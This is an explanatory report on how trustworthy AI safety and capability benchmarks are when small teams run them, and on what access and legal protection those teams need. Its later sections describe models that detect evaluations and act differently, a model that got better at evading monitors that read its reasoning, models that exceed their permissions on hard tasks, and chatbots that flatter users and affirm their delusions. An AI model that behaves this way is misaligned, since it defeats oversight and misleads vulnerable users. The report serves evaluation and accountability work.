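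A record score on a well-known benchmark should therefore be checked against a second test. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 roughly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar games, but tied with two rivals on new puzzles of the same kind. In one game, the model stated the hidden rules before making a move, which suggests that it had encountered something very similar before.

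#### Pelicans on bicycles

Simon Willison has for years asked each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle by writing SVG, code that describes images. He runs the test alone and has no scoring rule. The test is now so well known that people often suspect developers of training for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) answered that they would get caught, because he would try other animals and vehicles as soon as a model drew an excellent pelican.

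Dylan Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, carried out that check for about $80. He had seven models draw eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, and used an AI judge to rate the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the famous pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. Castillo then tested whether any developer did unusually well on pelicans, on bicycles or on the two together, after allowing for difficulty. Only one of the 21 estimates, for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles, was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

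The experiment could easily miss small effects, since its estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points on the judge's scale. It also compared each developer with the average developer, so if all seven had trained equally hard on pelicans, the results would have made pelicans on bicycles look easy to draw. The low raw ranking makes such uniform training unlikely. A developer could still have trained its model on SVG drawing in general, as Castillo notes Google openly does. That would raise scores for every animal, and few people would object to it.

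### When training against a test is welcome

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A tester who wants to change developers' behaviour has to accept some of this effect, because the test can only change their behaviour if they aim for a better score. Suppose a bad result on Spiral-Bench led a developer to train against flattery, and the model then flattered people less everywhere. Paech's scores might become less useful for comparing models, but they would have helped hold the developer accountable.

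A model trained or selected against a benchmark may improve only at what the benchmark rewards. LMArena defended private testing by saying it is "a positive thing" if it helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences, The Decoder reported. That argument holds as long as voters prefer better answers, but if they prefer flattering ones, a developer can please more voters with a worse model.

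Car makers have faced the same temptation. Regulators used to test diesel cars mainly in laboratories, with a fixed driving pattern, and Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and turned the pollution controls up. In 2013 a small team from West Virginia University drove two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW on ordinary American roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted up to about 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the BMW mostly complied. The researchers couldn't punish Volkswagen, but regulators followed up their May 2014 report, and the company admitted the cheating in September 2015. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) applies the legal term for such software to AI models that behave differently when they detect a test, which can happen without anyone intending it.

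A small team that sees a model's score jump can also change the known test procedure, most easily by rewording the questions. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which just reordering the answer options lowered models' accuracy on MMLU by up to 13%. For Spiral-Bench, Paech could rewrite the 30 opening messages to express the same delusions in different words. If the improvement disappeared, the model had probably learned the original wording.

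New scenarios are a harder test, especially if somebody else writes them and a different AI model plays the user. As with Hua's test, a much smaller gain on the new scenarios than on the public conversations would suggest training for the benchmark, but modest differences are hard to interpret with so few conversations. If scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 30 conversations has a standard error of about 3.7. Comparing two gains uses four such averages, which raises the standard error to about 7.3 points, so a difference of less than about 15 points could be chance. In some of the new scenarios, the user should be right, because otherwise a model that contradicted every user would do very well on a test of flattery.

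The tester should then try another interface. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) trained a small model on seven ways of describing the same software tools. On standard benchmarks, the model improved with the descriptions it had practised, but its success rate with others rose by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. Good behaviour learned through the API may likewise not carry over to other interfaces. For a chatbot, trying another interface means repeating some conversations by hand in the app, where Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT behaved differently.

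Evidence from real use would be the most persuasive, but the developer holds nearly all of it. A small team could ask volunteers to share their conversations from before and after an update, and count how often the model endorsed something false. Volunteers aren't typical users. They may also talk about different things after the update, so the team would need to compare conversations on similar subjects.

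## How sound are the measurements?

A benchmark score can mislead even if no question has leaked and no developer has trained for the test. Good small-team benchmarks can distinguish a very safe chatbot from a very unsafe one, but few are precise enough to rank models that score within several points of each other. The causes include small question sets, loose definitions, unreliable judge models and mistakes in answer keys. A change of settings can also move a score by more than 30 points.

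### What the name of a test promises

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assessed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks presented at six leading conferences. Only 16.0% included an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test for comparing models. Readers of the others had to judge for themselves whether one model's lead over another could be due to chance.

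Definitions were a bigger weakness. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the quality being measured had several parts, and a single score can't show which part a model is bad at. Many benchmarks also relied on data that was easy to get, 12.3% of them entirely and another 27.0% partly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

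These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covered only conference papers, so it left out hobbyists' leaderboards. There is little reason to expect those leaderboards to do better, since they can go online without anyone reviewing them.

One of the easiest checks is to see whether two tests of the same trait agree. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with similar ones. Such a comparison showed that Spiral-Bench and Tim Hua's test disagreed about Claude 4 Sonnet.

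A tester can also compare simulated conversations with real ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and these claims were much more common in longer conversations. Spiral-Bench looks for claims of consciousness but stops after 20 turns, so it may miss the worst of them. A sample of 19 people, many of them from a support group, can't show how common such conversations are, but a tester could use their logs to check whether a simulated user sounds like a real one.

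Some researchers now give models long, messy real-world jobs, such as building and shipping a product, instead of fixed questions. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* introduces CRUX, a group of 17 researchers who work this way. Their tests are much closer to what people care about, but a tester can run only a few of them, and one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

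### How big a lead has to be

A score of 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points and a 95% interval of about ±6.8 points, so the model's true score might be anywhere from 53% to 67%. If two such models each answer a separate set of 200 questions, their scores have to differ by about 9.6 points (6.8 × √2) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Most benchmarks give every model the same questions, which helps a lot. If the questions happen to be easy, they are easy for both models, and the luck cancels out. Only the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right can separate them. If those make up a share d of the test's n questions, the gap needed is roughly

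needed gap = 1.96 × √(d/n).

Two models whose errors are unrelated would differ on 48% of the questions, so they need the same 9.6-point gap as before. Models that differ on 20% need a gap of only 6.2 points, and those that differ on 10% need 4.4. This extra precision requires no extra testing, but the tester has to keep the result for every question, not just the totals.

Repeating the same questions can do little to make a score more precise. Artificial Analysis includes a set of 40 hard science problems in its index and runs each one five times. For a model that scores 60%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6.8 points if the model has a 60% chance of solving each problem on every run, the same as if there had been 200 problems. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest, the repeats add nothing and the interval is ±15 points. The actual interval is somewhere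 in between, so even a large tester's results can be very imprecise.

Larger tests give more precise scores. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for the exam of that name, reports intervals of about ±2 points on 2,500 questions. It also sensibly ranks each model by counting only the rivals that are clearly ahead, so five models with scores from 44.3% to 46.5% share second place. The rule is a little too strict, because it requires a gap of nearly 4 points when about 2.8 would be enough, even without comparing the models question by question. But treating a small lead as a tie does readers little harm.

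#### Thirty conversations

A test made of conversations is weaker than its number of replies suggests. Spiral-Bench produces 600 replies per model, but the 20 replies in one conversation aren't independent. If a model accepts a delusion in turn 3, it will probably still accept it in turn 4. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent replies is

effective number = 600 / (1 + 19r),

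where r is the correlation between replies in the same conversation. If r is 0.5, the 600 replies carry about as much information as 57 unrelated ones. With a standard deviation of 20 points between conversations, the 95% interval for the average of 30 would be about ±7 points. That is plenty to separate GPT-5's launch score of 87 from DeepSeek's 22, but not to separate two models in the 80s.

An average can also hide rare failures, which may matter more to a family choosing a chatbot. A chatbot that behaves well in 99% of its replies would slip at least once in about 18% of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰), if the slips were unrelated. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on simple questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly in a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated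 attempts and close variants. Repetition alone would explain most of that drop, since four unrelated attempts at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time.

### Repeating Spiral-Bench by hand

Kirgis and colleagues, a group mostly at Princeton, used the Spiral-Bench method to test ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the chat website that people ordinarily use. They took 14 of the method's 30 opening messages: five about mania or psychosis, five about conspiracies, and one from each of the other four groups. Running each message on both models, through both the API and the website, made 56 conversations of 20 turns each, or 1,120 replies. Kimi K2 played the user, as in Spiral-Bench. On the website, research assistants copied every message back and forth by hand, in temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't influence the next.

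Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for eight of Spiral-Bench's nine behaviours. They left out claims about being conscious, which were very common in the real chat logs. They scored each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3 on Spiral-Bench's strength scale, and a reply could contain several instances. The table shows the average total strength per reply according to the human graders, with standard errors in brackets.

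| Model and interface | Bad behaviour | Good behaviour | Treating delusions as true | Flattery | Pushback | Suggesting help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 3.57 (0.71) | 1.66 (0.25) | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.02 (0.40) | 0.77 (0.26) | 0.63 (0.18) | 1.50 (0.44) |
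| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 1.06 (0.25) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.44 (0.16) | 0.85 (0.27) |

#### The API and the website

ChatGPT-4o behaved far worse through the API than on the website. It scored 12.70 for bad behaviour, compared with 7.40, and showed only about an eighth as much good behaviour. OpenAI's documentation describes the API versions as the models used in ChatGPT, so testers had good reason to expect similar results. Hidden instructions, safety filters or extra training could explain the gap, but outsiders can't tell which.

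The most striking figure, that ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as much on the website, is also the least reliable. A score of 0.02 per reply over 280 replies adds up to about six points of strength, so the ratio depends on a handful of remarks.

ChatGPT-5 seems to show the opposite difference, behaving slightly worse on the website. But the gap in bad behaviour is only 0.31, well within chance, and the larger gap in good behaviour is less than two standard errors if the conversations are treated as independent. So the audit shows clearly that API results were a poor guide to website behaviour for one model, but the evidence is much less clear for ChatGPT-5.

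#### The two models

On the website, ChatGPT-5 showed less than a third of ChatGPT-4o's bad behaviour. The gap of 5.1 points is more than three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tendency to raise the emotional stakes fell about sixfold, but flattery only halved, and good behaviour hardly rose.

Kirgis and colleagues write that ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one flattering behaviour per turn, but their figure of 0.78 measures the strength of the flattery, not the number of instances. If a typical instance had a strength of 2, ChatGPT-5 would have flattered the user once every two or three replies, which is still a lot.

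ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often on the website, so they would look the same in a table of averages, but the timing also changed. ChatGPT-4o suggested it most around turn 4 and then less and less. ChatGPT-5 rarely did so at first and did so more towards the end, when a user in trouble would need it more.

ChatGPT-4o's behaviour also varied by subject. It showed more bad behaviour than good in all five website conversations about conspiracies, but more good than bad in three of the five about mania or psychosis. Someone with a conspiracy theory may therefore have got less resistance than someone with obvious symptoms.

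#### August and October

The most worrying result for testers came from running the same API test twice. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 conversations with Paech's from mid-August, using the same 14 opening messages and GPT-5 as the judge. ChatGPT-4o's behaviour hardly changed, but ChatGPT-5 went from showing about ten times as much bad behaviour as good to roughly the reverse.

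The most likely explanation for the reversal is that OpenAI had changed the model, because a change in the simulated user or the judge would probably have altered ChatGPT-4o's results too. The API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, refers to whichever version ChatGPT is using at the time. The size of the reversal is less certain, because the human graders found only about 2.6 times as much good behaviour as bad in October.

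OpenAI also sold a separate GPT-5 to most business customers, presumably the one that led Spiral-Bench's first table. So a headline calling "GPT-5" safe could have been true of one product and false of another on the same day. Testers should publish the exact API name and date with every score, and occasionally rerun an old model.

#### Did the graders agree?

The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across all behaviours. They agreed quite well on suggestions of outside help (0.68), poorly on flattery (0.21) and hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09). They often flagged the same passage under different labels. A "harmful advice" score from this method therefore means very little by itself.

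GPT-5 agreed with each human more than the humans agreed with each other, at 0.51 and 0.50. If the three graders' errors were unrelated, one can estimate how closely GPT-5 followed whatever all three were picking up:

√(0.51 × 0.50 / 0.41) ≈ 0.79.

The same calculation gives about 0.64 for each human. On this evidence the judge model was the most consistent of the three. But the calculation can't detect a mistake that all three graders shared, and a consistent grader can still misjudge what harms a person in a manic episode. Kirgis and colleagues think more training would have made the humans agree more. Their main results held whichever grader they used.

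The audit is a strong test of Spiral-Bench's interface and judge but a weak test of the rest, because it reused the opening messages and the simulated user, and Paech co-wrote it. It covered only 14 scenarios, had no conversations longer than 20 turns, and switched off ChatGPT's memory, a feature that might make delusions worse.

### Judges that misread some models more than others

A judge model can make many mistakes and still rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them. Suppose it catches 80% of flattering replies and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A model that flatters in 20% of its replies would score 24%, and one that flatters in 30% would score 31%. The gap shrinks, but the order is right. If the judge catches only half of the second model's flattery, perhaps because that flattery is subtler, the second model's score falls to 22% and it appears to flatter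 less than the first.

Something like this may have happened with CrucibleBench, which a group of friends built in their free time. It puts a model in a small text adventure where the model has to win a character's trust or work out who is in disguise. Running 13 models 50 times each cost $99.59. Software did most of the scoring, but a small Google model, Gemini Flash Lite, labelled what each model was trying to do in the dialogue. Those labels also determined how the characters reacted, so a wrong label could change the rest of the game.

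The friends then had a second judge label the same dialogue. The two judges agreed 50.3% of the time on whether a model had asked something relevant to its goal, compared with about 48% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 21.7% for one model to 84.8% for another. When the friends removed the parts of the score that depended most on the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from third place to ninth.

Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from the same family as the judge, so it is reasonable to suspect favouritism. But the removed parts also measured social skill, and Gemini may have been good at it. The leading models' margins of error also overlapped, so some of the drop could be noise. Disagreement between two judges shows that at least one is unreliable, but not which one.

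To address this, testers can use judges from several companies, as Spiral-Bench now does, although judges trained on similar data may favor the same style. They can also publish the ranking with each judge left out in turn. The most useful check is to have people grade a sample of replies from every ranked model, since high average agreement between people and the judge can hide one model whose replies the judge consistently misgrades.

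### Wrong answers in the answer key

A multiple-choice or short-answer test avoids most of these problems, but only if its answer key is right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected expert questions meant to be too hard for AI models. FutureHouse found many doubtful answers to its chemistry and biology questions, even though experts wrote them.

The way the organisers chose questions explains many of the wrong answers. Contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool, and a question went to human reviewers only if several leading models answered it wrongly. According to Scale Labs, about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this test. A good model nearly always fails a question whose official answer is wrong, because its correct answer is marked wrong. If 5% of the submissions had wrong answers and they all passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000,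 or 27%. Human reviewers then had to find them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

Any small team that keeps only the questions models get wrong will have the same problem. It can partly fix this by checking most carefully the questions where several good models give the same "wrong" answer.

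Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and set aside 689 whose validity they couldn't settle. The questions they repaired or set aside, nearly three quarters of the exam, did not all have wrong answers. Some of the repairs fixed ambiguous wording or missing information, and the best model on Scale's leaderboard scores 54.8% on the original exam, far more than the 27% it would get by answering only the accepted questions correctly.

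Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong. Part of that rise could be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used AI models' answers as one of their checks. The new answer key may therefore favour the answers models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. The researchers also work for Alibaba, whose models people compare on this exam.

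Errors in a test's answer key lower scores more as models improve. If 15% of the key is wrong, a model that should score 10% loses about 1.5 points, and one that should score 80% loses 12. The errors hardly mattered when the exam was new and every model failed it, but they now lower the scores of the models that people most want to compare.

The organisers have kept correcting a "rolling" version of the exam with help from outside experts. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Because the new set is smaller, the interval for a model that scores 60% widens from about ±2 points to ±3. The refinement is worth this loss of precision if the original answers were off by 7 to 10 points.

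### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar games, which can take many moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with an adapted one. The setups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, which outsiders can't read, and the software compresses long histories to fit the model's input limit.

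| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup (%) | Score, adapted setup (%) | Cost, standard setup (thousands of dollars) | Cost, adapted setup (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |

The adapted setup was cheaper as well as better, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to redo it. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, also did better with the adapted setup, scoring 100% in November compared with 70.3% on the standard one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, said that the perfect score needed the adapted setup, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the earlier model, simply led with 99.9%.

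*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the setup, or "harness". That goes too far, because the adapted setup, as ARC Prize describes it, preserves the model's own work and doesn't solve any part of a game. Both scores are genuine. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. The adapted one is a better guide to what a customer can get from the model with the right settings. The choice of setup can also change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on that setup but well below Astra's adapted score.

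#### Why outsiders may see less than a model can do

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. With those settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests in September suggest that the complaint had some merit.

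If a respected foundation can miss a third of a model's ability, a hobbyist can easily miss more. Developers know which settings suit their models and can afford to try many of them, while few individuals can spend $17,000 on one run. Developers can also test versions without the safeguards that customers get, whereas an outsider may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

A low score from a small team shows only that the team didn't get better performance from the model. This is most dangerous in tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, where people might take a low score as a sign that the model is safe. It also lets a developer easily blame any embarrassing result on poor testing. A tester can weaken that excuse by publishing every setting, inviting each developer to suggest better ones before publication, and reporting the default and tuned scores side by side. When testing for flattery,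 however, the tester should measure the chatbot with its default settings, because that is how most people use it.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models learn from text that includes papers about AI tests and published transcripts, so they can pick up what a test usually looks like. A model that recognises a test might act more carefully than it would with a real user. Training that rewards good behaviour in test-like situations could produce this difference even if the model has no intention to deceive.

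The problem seems to be growing. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes testing harder, because the simplest way to find out whether a model has detected a test is to read its reasoning. Outsiders also often can't see a closed model's full reasoning.

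Cheap simulated scenarios are especially easy for a model to recognise as tests. In Spiral-Bench, Paech's instructions require Kimi K2, which plays the user, to write in lowercase, never end the conversation and never want to do anything but talk. The user also has no history, and the opening messages are public. Kirgis and colleagues describe a conversation in which the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and finally in hospital, while still typing to ChatGPT-5. The model carried on as if this were normal. That doesn't show that it had noticed the simulation, but the implausible story was a good reason to suspect one.

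If a model suspects it is being tested, a good safety score is usually less convincing and a bad one more so. A model that encourages a delusion even though it may suspect a test is unlikely to be more careful with a real person. However, a model that takes the conversation for fiction may play along with the delusion as role-play and get a score that understates its safety.

A small team can make its scenarios harder to recognize as tests by basing them on real conversations, with the users' consent, and by including ordinary requests for help with cooking or homework. It can also run two versions of each scenario, one realistic and one that looks like a test, and compare the model's behavior. A difference would be strong evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested, while equal scores would be weaker evidence that it can't, because it may have identified both versions as tests.

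### Are the developers' own tests any better?

Most of the problems in this section also affect developers' own measurements, although a developer could cite any of them to dismiss a bad result from a hobbyist. Developers advertise scores on the same public benchmarks, which contain the same wrong answers, and they also use judge models. OpenAI helped to select the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and later found serious faults in many of them. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, whether the test comes from a company or an outsider.

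OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra describes the company's new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. This may be a real and important improvement. But if the test had 100 attempts, zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a model that was better at noticing tests would also score well. Outsiders would need the scenarios and transcripts to judge between these explanations.

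Developers can run far more trials than small teams, and they can see the model's full reasoning and test the exact version that customers will get. Small teams can make up for some of these disadvantages by publishing their work so that others can check it. Kirgis and colleagues could test Spiral-Bench's judge because Paech had released his code, and CrucibleBench put its data online and asked outsiders to look for mistakes.

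But a benchmark that is open to checking may never be checked. Humanity's Last Exam got several audits because it was famous and companies were quoting it. An obscure leaderboard may contain just as many errors without anyone looking for them. A small team that wants its scores taken seriously would do well to ask another tester to repeat part of the work before a developer has a reason to attack it.

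### What to ask about a score

- What exactly did the model have to do to earn the score, and does another test of the same quality agree?
- How many separate questions or conversations did the tester use, and is the lead bigger than the margin of error?
- Who or what graded the answers, and how well does that grader agree with people on this particular model?
- Has anyone outside the team checked a sample of the answers?
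- Which version of the model did the tester use, on what date, through which interface and with what settings?
- Could the model have recognised the test, and would that have raised or lowered its score?

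## What support would let small teams keep testing?

The cheapest way for developers to help small teams would be to promise not to close the teams' accounts and to keep model versions unchanged long enough to test. Funding matters more for tests in which a model works for hours, but funders can influence what gets tested. It would probably take a law to make developers respond to serious findings. Companies and governments have tried parts of all these measures, but mostly for security researchers and professional evaluators, so one-person projects like Paech's often aren't covered.

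### Permission to test

AI developers' terms of service usually forbid users to get around a model's safeguards or ask for harmful material, and they let the company close an offender's account. These terms pose little risk to a tester who sends mathematics problems. But testing whether a chatbot will encourage a suicidal user requires starting the kind of conversation that the terms prohibit, and an automatic filter can't easily identify it as a test.

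In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image model reproduced other people's work. It gave no warning or refund, and it also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

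Much of this evidence comes from the experience of the researchers and their colleagues, and they withheld most details to protect people's identities. It shows that suspensions happen but not how often. Lawsuits look like a smaller danger. American law lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, but the closest generative AI example that Longpre and colleagues give is a dispute between two large companies. OpenAI, which The New York Times was suing, argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

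Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for reporting flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue these testers. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also try not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore any account it had penalised by mistake. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and avoid harming users. Universities or non-profits could vet the testers. Neither promise would cover crimes, such as generating illegal images, because a company can't excuse those.

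The proposal borrows a rule from computer security, where researchers who find a security hole usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days so that the company can fix it. This rule suits benchmarks badly because a score for how much a model flatters users gives an attacker nothing to exploit, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the 90 days are over. A safe harbour for benchmarks should let testers publish scores immediately and delay only the details that would help somebody do harm.

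Progress since 2024 has been uneven. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety. The scope remained unclear, and "academic" may exclude hobbyists. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. IBM (2025) published a safe harbour that month, but only for research on security flaws.

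HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who hunt for security flaws, has since written a standard promise, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service and won't take legal action over it. The definition covers any "unintended outcome", which could include flattery. It may exclude people who demand payment before revealing a finding or who copy the model to build a competitor. The statement includes no appeals process for suspended accounts, and it protects only research that the tester reports to the company. The January launch announcement (HackerOne, 2026) named no company that had adopted the statement and mentioned Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer.

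In November 2025, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues collected the ordinary terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI for *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026). They concluded that the terms would still prohibit independent work on how easily users can break a model's safeguards. They suggest a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. That would work well for a university with an ethics committee. Paech doesn't have one, so the addendum would need another way to vet individuals, such as a non-profit that reviews their plans.

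Governments have done a little more. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop, but that policy doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate against qualifying outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains this promise. That chapter covers systemic risks from the most advanced models, so a hobbyist who tests models for flattery may not qualify.

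### How much of a model to show outsiders

Most small teams can test only what a developer sells. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the model can do. Limits on how fast customers can send requests may also leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside testers looking for dangerous abilities.

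| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the replies | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine the model's internal workings in full and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step change in ability |

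The information that companies share with testers can include training data, safeguards and the company's own test results. Testers also need enough time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest category of testing time that Charnock and colleagues describe is more than 20 working days.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, approached access from the security side in a project that Google supported. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Their matrix has six types of access, from sending prompts to using the developer's computing infrastructure, and seven risks:

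- theft of the model
- rebuilding its abilities elsewhere
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental leaks
- stolen passwords
- access that stays open after the work has finished

The report gives each combination of access and risk an indicative severity rating, then proposes safeguards for each risk and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both.

The main security risks with a two-person team working from home are accidental leaks, stolen passwords and forgotten accounts, because the team has no security staff. It is no more likely than a large firm to want to steal a model. A developer can reduce all three risks by issuing accounts that expire automatically and give access only to what the work requires. With those precautions, a vetted two-person team could reasonably have AL1 access before a model's release, plus the next-word probabilities from AL2.

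Those probabilities would save a small team money. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer on a multiple-choice question, the tester can record 0.6 instead of asking the question many times to estimate how often the model gets it right. This works less well when a model reasons at length first, because the reasoning varies from run to run. The probabilities would also let the team run the question-order check for contamination. But a developer's competitors could use them to work out details such as the model's size.

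AL3 is a much bigger risk. If a team could retrain a model or use a version without safeguards, someone who hacked the team's laptop could use that version to plan a cyberattack. A small team that needs this access should work under supervision at the developer's office or with a larger evaluator.

Frozen model versions would probably help small teams more than deeper access. ChatGPT-5 appeared to change while its API name stayed the same, which made Spiral-Bench's results hard to repeat. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the company built it. A tester could then show that two people had tested the same model, or that the company sold a different model from the one it let them test. Keeping old versions available costs more than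 labelling them because they occupy expensive computers, but a few months would usually be enough to repeat a disputed result.

None of this helps when a model isn't on sale. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, and that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Only testers with special access can then keep testing such models, which may be the ones that most need outside testing.

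According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and to give those evaluators adequate access. A signatory is exempt if it has shown that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators need academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security rules. A small team could easily have the expertise but be unable to meet the security rules. If that happened often, developers could use the second exemption to avoid independent assessment. Governments could prevent this by paying for secure equipment that small teams share.

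### Who should pay

A small team that tests one model from each of five companies four times a year would do 20 runs. At Vals AI's rates, 20 runs of 100 agent tasks each would cost roughly $32,000 to $64,000 a year. If each run instead cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3, which were between $17,000 and $48,000, the total would be $340,000 to $960,000. A hobbyist with a grant might be able to afford the smaller budget but could hardly afford the larger one.

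Some developers give researchers free or discounted API credits. These probably cost the developer less than the list price, but the developer decides who gets them. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped, and some applicants never heard back. It would be better for several developers to pool credits and let an outside body distribute them. No company could then cut off a particular critic, and testers could use the credits on every participating company's models.

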